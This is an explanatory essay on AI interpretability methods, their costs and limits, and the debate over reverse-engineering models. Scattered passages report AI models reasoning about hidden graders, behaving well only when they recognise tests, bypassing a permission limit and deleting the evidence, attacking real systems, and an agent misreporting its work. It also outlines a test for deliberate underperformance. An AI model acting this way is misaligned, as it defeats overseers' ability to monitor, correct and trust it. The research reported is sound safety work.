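Suppose a model is completing "The capital of the country where the Colosseum stands is". A feature for "Italy" with strength 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to a later feature that promotes "Rome". A feature for "capital" with strength 2 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 0.8, and an error term contributes 0.2. "Italy" therefore accounts for 60 per cent of the total of 2.5. A program computes all such contributions, removes the ones that hardly affect the answer, and draws the rest as a graph.

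The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening on that model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, its graph included features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". Replacing these with features for California made the model answer "Sacramento".

Anthropic's researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even their graphs capture only a small part of the computation. A graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours to understand. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the transcoder without error terms chose the same next token as the original model for only about half of a varied set of prompts.

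Freezing the attention patterns leaves a large gap in the graphs. A graph can show that information moved from "Colosseum" to the last word, but not why an attention head attended to "Colosseum". Later in 2025, Anthropic extended the method to trace this step too. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model may answer a question precisely because a feature for refusing was inactive. The transcoder can also reach the same output as the network through different steps. If the network computes one result from another in three steps, a cross-layer feature may go directly from the first to the last.

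Interventions can't fully settle which route is right. Google DeepMind names self-repair as an obstacle. When a researcher disables one component, others make up for it, which hides how much it mattered. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to neuroscientists who showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity because of a statistical error. The paper recommends that researchers test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

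Cross-layer transcoders also grow faster than the models they imitate. In an 80-layer model, features in the first layer need 80 decoder matrices, one for each layer they write to, features in the second need 79, and so on, for a total of 3,240. With 262,144 features in each layer, the transcoder would have about 7.1 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as the model. It would still have only 21 million features, fewer than the 30 million that Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Doubling a model's depth at the same width roughly doubles its parameters but quadruples the number of decoder matrices. Features that write to only one layer avoid this, but their graphs have more steps to follow.

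Human time grows even faster, because each graph explains only one token. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it answers. At two hours per graph, one person would need about ten working years to read all the graphs. That is impractical, so researchers have to guess in advance which tokens matter.

### Tools that answer in words

Several newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, so the analyst doesn't have to work out what a feature means. Training a language model to write these descriptions requires a way to score them, and no one has a list of correct descriptions to compare them with.

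Activation oracles get around the problem by training on questions with known answers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an oracle as a low-rank fine-tune of the monitored model, with the activations placed in its prompt. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that the answers come from the text that produced the activations. If the text was about the Colosseum, the trainer can ask whether the text mentions a building and check the oracle's answer. But an auditor wants to ask about things that are not in the text, such as a hidden goal, and the training gives no direct evidence that the oracle answers those questions as accurately.

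Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026. An NLA uses two fine-tuned copies of the target model. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a short English text $z$. The other, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

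$$\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2,$$

where AR is the reconstructor. Suppose $h$ is (3, 4). If one description leads the reconstructor to (3, 3), the error is 1, and if another leads it to (0, 4), the error is 9. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the first. Both copies begin with a round of imitation training on explanations that another language model wrote, which gets them started in readable English.

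Anthropic already uses natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that NLAs revealed cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. In another case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview bypassed a permission limit and then deleted the evidence. The NLA's text described the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection.

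### How can anyone check the descriptions?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the objection that a text can let the reconstructor recover an activation without explaining it. For example, the verbaliser could repeat the prompt, and a reconstructor that is a copy of the model could process that prompt and arrive at much the same activation. The score would be near-perfect, but the auditor would learn nothing new.

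*From Correlation to Cause* notes that NLA explanations also include false claims about the text the model was reading, and that the rate of these claims did not fall with training. These claims can be checked against the text, but claims about the model's thoughts are harder to refute. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the example of an NLA that describes a baking recipe as text about dogs. This description is unlikely to reflect the model's computation, but the essay avoids calling it false because nobody can rule out that the model represented dogs for some reason.

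Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Part of the reason may be that the reconstructor makes a single guess for each description. For example, if an activation were just one number, one description might fit −1 and 1 equally often, while another might fit 0 three quarters of the time and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. The best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so both descriptions get the same training signal even though an activation of 2 is impossible under the first. Chen's Flow-NLA instead learns the whole distribution of activations that fit a description. It kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of invented detail.

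Bazzani and Mossing used Qwen3-8B to test NLAs on questions with known answers. In one test, Qwen had to infer the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of four to eight activations than when it read the text itself. The activations therefore seem to hold information that Qwen can't state when asked, though the NLA's verbaliser is a copy of Qwen and may have added some guesses.

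Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. A stronger model can output more of the information it has, so an NLA has less to reveal on this test, and researchers have to devise new tests as models improve.

In another test, the model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, and then one with a wrong option marked. If it answered the last question wrongly, a judge had to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the error. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. This fits the earlier finding that such tools didn't help an agent predict the effect of editing a prompt.

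With more training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a mathematics problem or to indicate when a book was written. Details that help reconstruct the activation seem to have displaced details that help an auditor. As with SAEs, a better reconstruction score doesn't reliably mean a more useful tool.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by using a judge model to reward true statements about the text and penalise false ones. They applied this reward only for the last 50 steps because longer use made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, which meant fewer errors but also less information for an auditor.

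Predictive concept decoders are designed to make their answers checkable. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes an encoder that compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a separate decoder that answers questions from that list alone. The decoder first learns to predict the model's output on large amounts of web text, then to answer users' questions. If it answers that the model is hiding something, a person can look at the concepts it used. The person still has to trust the labels on those concepts, so some of the difficulty of interpreting SAE features remains.

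### What the tools cost to run

Parameter counts for the 80-layer model differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

| Tool | Parameters | Multiple of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens, all layers | 5.4 billion | 0.08 |
| NLA, one layer | up to 140 billion | 2 |
| SAEs, all layers | 344 billion | 5 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 7.1 trillion | 100 |

The NLA is slow to use, although it appears to need little computation here. If a description is 100 tokens long, the verbaliser has to run about 100 times for each activation. Describing every token of a transcript at one layer would take about 100 times as much computation as the original model needed to process the transcript.

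Bazzani and Mossing therefore tried averaging the activations over a window of tokens and describing the average. With a window of 64, the same transcript would need fewer than two runs of the verbaliser per token. Whether averaging loses information depends on how widely that information is spread across the tokens. Some test models were hiding a secret word, and the descriptions mentioned it far more often at the start of a reply than elsewhere. Any averaging made the word harder to find. When Qwen invented a fact in a clerical task because a tool was broken, signs of the invention ran through the whole passage, and averaging made them clearer until the window was longer than the passage.

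### Can AI do the interpreting?

If AI systems could interpret models, the amount of interpretation could grow with compute instead of with the number of trained researchers. In an early test in 2023, OpenAI tried using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. The explanations improved when a more capable model wrote them but got worse when the neurons came from a larger model.

Researchers usually use a strong model to explain a weaker one, which doesn't help them explain the strongest model in existence. But the explainer doesn't have to be strong, at least for describing single neurons. Steinhardt reported in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* (2024) that a system built from open models with 8 billion parameters wrote descriptions as good as people's or slightly better. These descriptions mostly summarise the texts on which a neuron fires, and a small model can summarise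 those texts even if it can't do what the large model does with them.

tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, makes the broader claim that weaker models can interpret larger ones. The essay relies on the hypothesis that different models converge on similar internal representations. The match found earlier between layers of a small and a large Qwen model gives this some support, but a weak model is least able to describe the concepts that only the strong one has.

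Oracles and NLAs avoid the mismatch because they start as copies of the target, so a larger model gets a larger explainer. But if the target conceals things, its copy may too, which would make the explainer's reports hard to trust. Barez and colleagues treat models that interpret themselves as a separate line of research, and want researchers to validate the models' reports before relying on them.

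Checking an explanation can be easier than finding it. A weak model, or a person, can test the claim that some neuron makes a model say "Rome" by switching the neuron off. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes a training method based on this difference. The research organisation Transluce plans to train an "oversight model" to predict the results of experiments on another model. Each experiment is a Python program that changes something, such as the prompt, activations or weights, and measures the effect.

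For example, a program can test whether a model deliberately underperforms in tests by generating 20 coding tasks and running the model on each with and without a label saying that it is a safety evaluation. A judge rates every reply from 0 to 10, and the program reports underperformance if the average is more than 1.5 points higher without the label. The oversight model then learns to predict which kinds of task produce that result. The correct answers come from running the program, so the training data can't be wrong about what happened, although the judge's ratings can still be poor. Steinhardt also hypothesizes that any well-defined question about a model can be written as a program like this. The July 2026 plan is to build the system in stages and test at each stage whether the approach is on track.

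*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* similarly argues that interpretability assistants will improve as developers give them more data and compute. In the paper that introduced predictive concept decoders, Vincent Huang and colleagues found that with more training data, the concepts became clearer and the decoder performed better. The NLA results are a reason for caution, because that tool's usefulness did not track performance on its training objective.

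Automating interpretability research has a similar weakness, because its results are often hard to check. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* predicts that AI will make progress in interpretability if a program can verify the results, which is often not possible at present. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a system that checks AI-written research for coherence, reproducibility and how far its findings generalize. For example, the system caught an agent that claimed to have switched off components when its code had not. The talk adds that researchers don't yet have a good way to evaluate the evaluating agents.

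### Is full reverse-engineering still the goal?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and would focus on practical problems instead. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already concluded that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him that year. Besides SAE error and self-repair, the team points to how people now use models, since a system that writes long chains of thought, calls tools and talks to users over many turns involves far more than predicting a single word.

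The Google DeepMind team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAE features did no better. Google DeepMind concludes that a very incomplete understanding can still be useful. It advises researchers to choose a task with a measurable result, try simple methods such as prompting and probes first, and develop something complicated only when those fail.

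Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a related case in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They want the field to judge its work by the decisions it makes possible, though they do not ask anyone to abandon basic research. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. The paper also cites a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled models better than interpretability methods did.

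Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and think the mechanistic goal is misguided. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They note that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and they recommend studying patterns across many neurons and steering those directly. The Sonnet 4.5 case supports their preferred method. Their argument about length is weaker, because an auditor rarely needs the whole model in a paragraph, and engineers maintain programs with millions of lines that none of them could hold in mind. Their claim that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent" also dates from May 2025, before auditors used NLAs on new Claude models.

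*The limited upside of interpretability* raises a more theoretical objection. Some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict their behavior faster than running them. The essay argues that if an AI agent interacting with the world is such a system, knowledge of its smallest parts won't yield reliable forecasts, though coarser models of the agent might.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) aim to find coarser descriptions that people can rely on. They borrow from renormalisation, the method physicists use to work out which details still matter when they look at a system at a larger scale. For example, averaging neighbouring pairs in the series 5, 7, 5, 7, 9, 11, 9, 11 gives 6, 6, 10, 10. The small alternation disappears but the jump in the middle remains, so physicists would call the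 jump relevant at this scale and the alternation irrelevant.

SAEs already behave a little like this, since a larger dictionary may split a "scientist" feature into separate features for Einstein and Turing. But the researcher chooses the dictionary's size, which may not match any scale at which the network organises its knowledge. Greenspan and colleagues want to find those natural scales and then bound how much the discarded details could change the result. Without such a bound, an analyst could average away the one detail that triggers a harmful action. They are proposing a research agenda and don't claim that networks obey the physics exactly.

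Supporters of full reverse-engineering also worry about what practical tests miss. Leo Gao, who replied to Google DeepMind that the ambitious programme was far from dead, thinks a fix based on real understanding is more likely to keep working when models change. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that measuring interpretability against simple baselines favours methods that pass the test over those that produce understanding. It says NLAs fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the verbaliser can invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for.

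Rare failures are the best reason to understand how a model works internally. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion uses, a million tests have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how the Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate such risks without seeing an example. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, and use that structure to calculate how often the model would fail on a given range of inputs. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate. The centre has set out the mathematical problems it would need to solve and is still working on them.

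Anthropic had been the large company most committed to the full programme. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the company's interpretability team had moved most of its effort to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

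Google DeepMind stressed its disappointment with the old methods, while Lindsey stresses Anthropic's growing need for interpretability. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it writes will reveal less about how it reached an answer. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators needed to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, which required methods they could use already rather than ones that might explain everything in ten years.

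At least one company is still interested in the older goal. In 2026, OpenAI held talks about buying or working with Goodfire, where Cammarata argues that most neurons are already understandable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in that work.

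## What does it cost to train a network to be interpretable?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer finished networks. Another option is to train networks that are easier to understand. According to the tradeoff claim, such a network will perform worse than an ordinary one with the same training budget. Statisticians were arguing about this claim long before large language models existed.

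### Accuracy and simplicity

In his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Leo Breiman argued that the most accurate predictors are usually not simple. He compared decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, with random forests, in which many trees vote. A person can follow the questions in a single tree but not the combined vote of a forest. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. The gap in accuracy varied with the data: on diabetes records, a tree misclassified 25.3 per cent of cases and a forest 24.2 per cent, while on printed letters the figures were 12.4 and 3.4 per cent.

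Breiman also noticed that very different models often predict about equally well. For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five out of 30 variables for a regression, and several of them may fit the data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. He saw it as a problem because each model leads to a different conclusion about which variables matter.

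Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, used the same effect to defend simple models. Her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that if many varied models are nearly as accurate as the best one, some are probably simple. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did. She also objected to explaining complex models after training, arguing that an explanation that matched such a model in every case would be as complex as the model, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases.

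Her argument is stronger for tables of data than for text or images. Each column in a table already means something because a person decided to record it, so a few short rules about a few columns can be accurate. Outcomes such as rearrest also depend heavily on chance. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and colleagues later argued that this randomness makes near-ties between models more common, since no model can predict the random part.

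A single pixel means almost nothing, so an image network has to build edges, textures and objects out of pixels before it can apply any rule about cats. A person may not be able to name what it builds. Words do have meanings, but predicting the next one well takes grammar, a vast number of facts and the preceding text, and no short list of rules could predict it nearly as well. A relatively readable network may still exist among the many that predict text equally well, and Rudin pointed to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. But the argument doesn't show how to find such a network or how much effort the search would take.

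### A fixed cost or a growing one?

The capability-interpretability frontier is the best performance a network can reach at each level of interpretability for a given training budget. A developer whose network is below the frontier can improve both, but once the network is on the frontier, making it more interpretable means giving up performance. A larger budget or a better training method can move the frontier.

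For the strongest models, the important question is how the cost changes with scale. If we leave out the part of the loss that no model can remove, a language model's loss roughly follows a power law in its training compute $C$:

$$L(C) = A\,C^{-a}.$$

One kind of constraint multiplies the loss by a constant factor $k$. If loss is proportional to $C^{-a}$, where $C$ is compute, the constrained network needs $k^{1/a}$ times as much compute to match an ordinary one. For example, if $a$ is 0.05 and the constraint raises the loss by 7.2 per cent, the network needs about four times the compute, whatever its size.

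Another kind of constraint lowers the exponent from $a$ to $b$. Let $C$ be the ordinary network's compute divided by the compute at which the two networks perform equally well. The constrained network then needs $C^{a/b-1}$ times as much compute to match the ordinary network's performance. The table compares the two kinds of constraint for $a$ = 0.05 and $b$ = 0.045.

| Ordinary network's compute | Extra compute with a constant factor | Extra compute with a worse exponent |
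|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | none |
| 1,000 | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 million | 4 times | 4.6 times |
| 1 billion | 4 times | 10 times |

The worse exponent appears to be the smaller penalty until compute has grown about 260,000-fold. It is also easy to miss in small experiments, because it raises the loss by less than 2 per cent over a 30-fold range of compute.

### Removing most of the weights

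The weight-sparse transformers described earlier, which OpenAI published in November 2025, are the clearest evidence of a tradeoff in language models. After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping two weights out of (0.9, −0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives (0.9, −0.7, 0, 0). A deleted weight could return if a later update made it large enough. They began training with all the weights and usually reduced the number they kept over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

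To find a circuit, they gave every node a switch and trained the switches with the model's weights fixed. The objective combined the loss on one task with a penalty for each node left on. A switch jumps between on and off, so it has no useful gradient, and they used the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 per cent for the right answer.

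A sparse model had circuits about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense model (one with no weights removed) with the same pretraining loss. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Spending that much extra compute on a dense model would lower its loss by 21 to 29 per cent, using the exponent of 0.05 given above.

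Some of this inefficiency may be avoidable, because many neurons die during training and the software does little to exploit the zeros. But Gao and colleagues don't expect networks with zeros scattered through their matrices ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and they don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

Larger models improve the tradeoff between capability and interpretability, because a wider network has more places to put the same number of nonzero weights. But they take more compute to train, because the current method still computes gradients for the weights that are zero. Training for longer was no substitute for a larger model, since it lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. Keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights also proved difficult. The range of sizes is therefore too small to show whether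 the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute is constant or would grow with scale.

In return, researchers get explanations good enough to predict new mistakes. One sparse model had to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another. Its circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the whole text, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake, so researchers can also learn something about ordinary models by studying a sparse one.

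They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. With bridges, a developer might train sparse models only for a narrow, important set of behaviours, such as deception.

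Even in these models, the researchers relied on knowing the task. The circuit for closing strings uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

### Can one weight have a meaning?

In a weight-sparse transformer, the weights set to zero are easy to interpret because they do nothing. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether each remaining weight has a meaning of its own across all the text the model sees. They deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess at when the weight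 matters. For instance, one weight mattered mostly around words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

They tested each guess about where a weight matters by deleting the weight, then restoring it only at the predicted places in the text, and then only everywhere else. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it at the predicted places lowers the loss to 2.001, the guess recovers 90 per cent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, those places account for 10 per cent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which here is 0.9. A guess passes if it scores at least 0.75 and covers no more than half of the text. The limit on coverage rules out guesses such as "always".

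The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero weights passed on new text. In the stricter test, the average over ten new samples had to pass reliably.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
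| Pythia 70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between the two story models is the fairest because they have the same architecture. In the stricter test, sparsity raised their share of weights with a reliable short description about sixfold. Still, at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no such description. Among weights with a large effect on the loss, roughly a quarter had one. Dense models had hardly any single weights with so large an effect. This doesn't make a dense model unreadable, since its neurons may be easier to describe than its single weights, as Tigges and colleagues found. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

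### A model trained with labelled concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at Guide Labs, an interpretability company, tried a much less demanding constraint at a much larger scale. Julius Adebayo, whose 2018 study of heatmaps came up earlier, supervised the project. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64. It has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens.

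Equally accurate networks can have contradictory explanations (the Rashomon effect), so an explanation found after training may describe a chance result of one training run. Partly for this reason, Madsen and colleagues fixed a list of concepts in advance and trained the model to use them.

To make the list, they had a language model from Mistral describe 44 million short passages, which produced about 500 million tags. They grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged duplicates. The final list has 33,732 labels, nearly all for subject matter. Only eight concern alignment, so the list is better suited to showing what a model is writing about, such as tax law, than whether it is hiding something. A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages in the training data.

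The study checked the labels with people. When shown only the words most typical of a concept, they found a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of responses and called the words noisy or incoherent in 17 per cent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the language model's names scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. The study tested the list but not whether people could use the trained model's explanations to predict its behaviour.

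The concept module sits between the top layer and the matrix that turns activations into words. It splits the final vector $h$ into three parts,

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts. The second, $\hat u$, is a weighted sum of directions for about 101,000 further concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever remains. If $W_y$ is the output matrix's row for token $y$, the token's score is

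$$\ell_y = \hat k\cdot W_y + \hat u\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y.$$

For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the labelled concepts might contribute 4 to the score of "Rome", the unlabelled ones 5 and the residual 1, for a total of 10. An analyst could divide the 4 among individual labelled concepts, such as Italian cities.

Three extra training objectives make the module use its concepts. The first trains it to detect the labelled concepts. Each label applies to a whole passage, so detecting the concept at any masked token counts. If the module gives a concept probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, the probability for the passage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64. The second objective trains the unlabelled concepts to rebuild what the labelled ones leave out, and the third discourages overlap between the two groups. During much of training, the researchers also randomly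 replaced the module's predictions with the correct labels. Without this, the model can encode extra information in a concept. The "sports" concept, for example, might also encode gender.

### What the "fixed offset" measures

Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary and diffusion models of different sizes, with and without the module. They conclude that interpretability adds a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale. But their scaling analysis applies this description to the exponents, not to a constant factor like the one in the arithmetic above, and a change in the exponent makes the cost vary with scale.

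| Model | Loss exponent | Estimated lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.060 | 1.857 |
| Ordinary with module | 0.070 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 2.658 |
| Diffusion with module | 0.072 | 1.942 |

These figures imply that models with the module improve faster and eventually overtake the others, but Madsen and colleagues suggest that the module's relative size explains the pattern. The list of concepts is the same size in every model, so the module makes up about 89 per cent of the smallest model and only 4 per cent of Steerling-8B. It holds the smallest models back, which makes the later improvement look steeper.

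The estimates of the lowest possible loss are also hard to take literally. They are supposed to measure how unpredictable the text is, and adding a module to the model can't make the text more predictable. For the ordinary models, the 90 per cent confidence intervals are 1.52 to 1.93 without the module and 0.49 to 1.59 with it, so they overlap slightly.

Madsen and colleagues also describe their compute range as three orders of magnitude, but their listed budgets span a factor of only 17 without the module and 31 with it. The worse exponent in the earlier example differs by just 0.005. The module's burden on small models may have shifted the exponents by 0.010 to 0.019 in the opposite direction, which could easily hide such a difference. The analysis doesn't report how much extra compute the module needs to reach the same loss at each scale, which a developer would want to know.

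Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much training compute as the largest models in the fits. Its loss was 2.72, while the better of two formulas predicted 2.61. This is fairly good evidence that the loss of such models is predictable. It is little evidence of how the module affects performance, because the comparison models of that size come from other developers and were trained on different data.

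The clearest evidence that training for interpretability reduces performance comes from a smaller experiment, in which Madsen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without the residual. Without it, every prediction has to go through the concepts. The model without the residual had clearly higher loss throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending from four options, it scored about 31 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the model with the residual and 25 per cent for guessing. Steerling-8B keeps the residual, so its good performance depends partly on a channel that its concepts don't explain.

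On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent before instruction tuning. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8 per cent, so Steerling-8B scored about 10 per cent lower. It scored higher than Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but nearly 16 points below OLMo 2 7B, the best of the six. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6 per cent on a partly different set of six benchmarks, 26 per cent below the average of five comparable models.

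The module may not be responsible for all of this gap. The other models had more compute, and Steerling's original training data contained little mathematics or code. The researchers also masked too much of the text late in pretraining, and the model's score on a broad knowledge exam fell by about a quarter from its peak before it recovered with further training.

### How much does the module explain?

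The module explains how the final vector becomes a word. In the Colosseum example, it might show that a concept for Italian cities favoured "Rome", but not how the layers below got from the Colosseum to Italy. Any hidden reasoning would happen in those layers, which are as opaque as in other transformers. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't make the whole model understandable. This limited scope also helps to explain why their constraint has much smaller drawbacks than weight sparsity, which applies to every layer.

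The split into three parts is always exact, even if the concepts are useless, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. Madsen and colleagues therefore judge the module by four metrics, which they report after each stage of training.

| Metric | Pretraining | Further training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
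| Overlap of labelled and unlabelled concepts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Share of the score from concepts | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between concepts and their names (1 to 5) | 3.730 | 3.770 | 3.810 |

Almost any module would have a tiny concept loss, because nearly all the labels are absent from any given passage. In one test, the labelling model assigned about eight labels to each passage. A module that ignored the text and gave every label a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a concept loss of about 0.0022, which is the same as Steerling's when rounded to three decimal places.

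The share from concepts includes both labelled and unlabelled concepts, so 0.893 doesn't mean that concepts with human labels account for 89 per cent of a prediction. It also counts contributions in full even when they cancel out. If labelled concepts add 6 to a word's score, unlabelled ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the share is 11/12, or 0.92, even though the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

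For the last metric, a language model rates how well a concept's name matches the words that its direction promotes most. The ratings come from the same Mistral model that wrote the names, so they may be biased towards its own associations. People's ratings of the trained concepts would be better evidence.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that all four metrics improved with compute in the smaller models. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping the two groups apart, while more training text mainly improved how well concepts matched their names. The company suggests that a larger model has more room for concepts and that more data clarifies what they mean. These results support the view that a larger model need not be harder to interpret, but only for the company's own interface and the metrics it chose.

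The predictions for Steerling-8B were also less consistent than the company's account implies. Guide Labs says the overlap between the two groups was better than predicted. The prediction from total compute was 2.16, and the measured value after the further training was 1.55. But the formula that separates parameters from data, which fits the smaller models better, predicted 0.62, so the measured overlap was two and a half times that prediction.

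Steering tests whether a concept's direction controls the model. After pretraining, about a third of the tested concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered the model towards them. They then trained the model on steering itself, using about 400 million tokens with more precise labels. In the finished base model, steering scored 1.148 out of 2 on a combined measure of how strongly the concept appeared and how well the text read. Asking the earlier version for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.156.

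### Similar documents are not causes

Steerling-8B can also point to training data that resembles its output. It turns a passage of output into a vector and searches an index of the 11 billion training passages for the closest matches. The index compresses each passage's vector from 4,096 bytes to 64 and still takes up about 808 gigabytes. When Madsen and colleagues searched for 1,000 passages that were already in the index, the search returned the right passage in the top ten results 96.8 per cent of the time. Compression therefore does little harm, but the test did not measure whether the search finds the training data that led the model to an answer.

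Unlike the influence functions described earlier, Steerling's search measures only similarity, and Madsen and colleagues say that it doesn't establish a cause. The index also comes from a different model, so a small network has to translate Steerling's vectors before the search. The results may therefore reflect how that model represents similarity as well as how Steerling does. A user checking a factual claim may need only a document on the same subject. But the search would probably fail for subliminal learning, because a list of numbers that trained a model to prefer owls doesn't resemble a sentence about owls.

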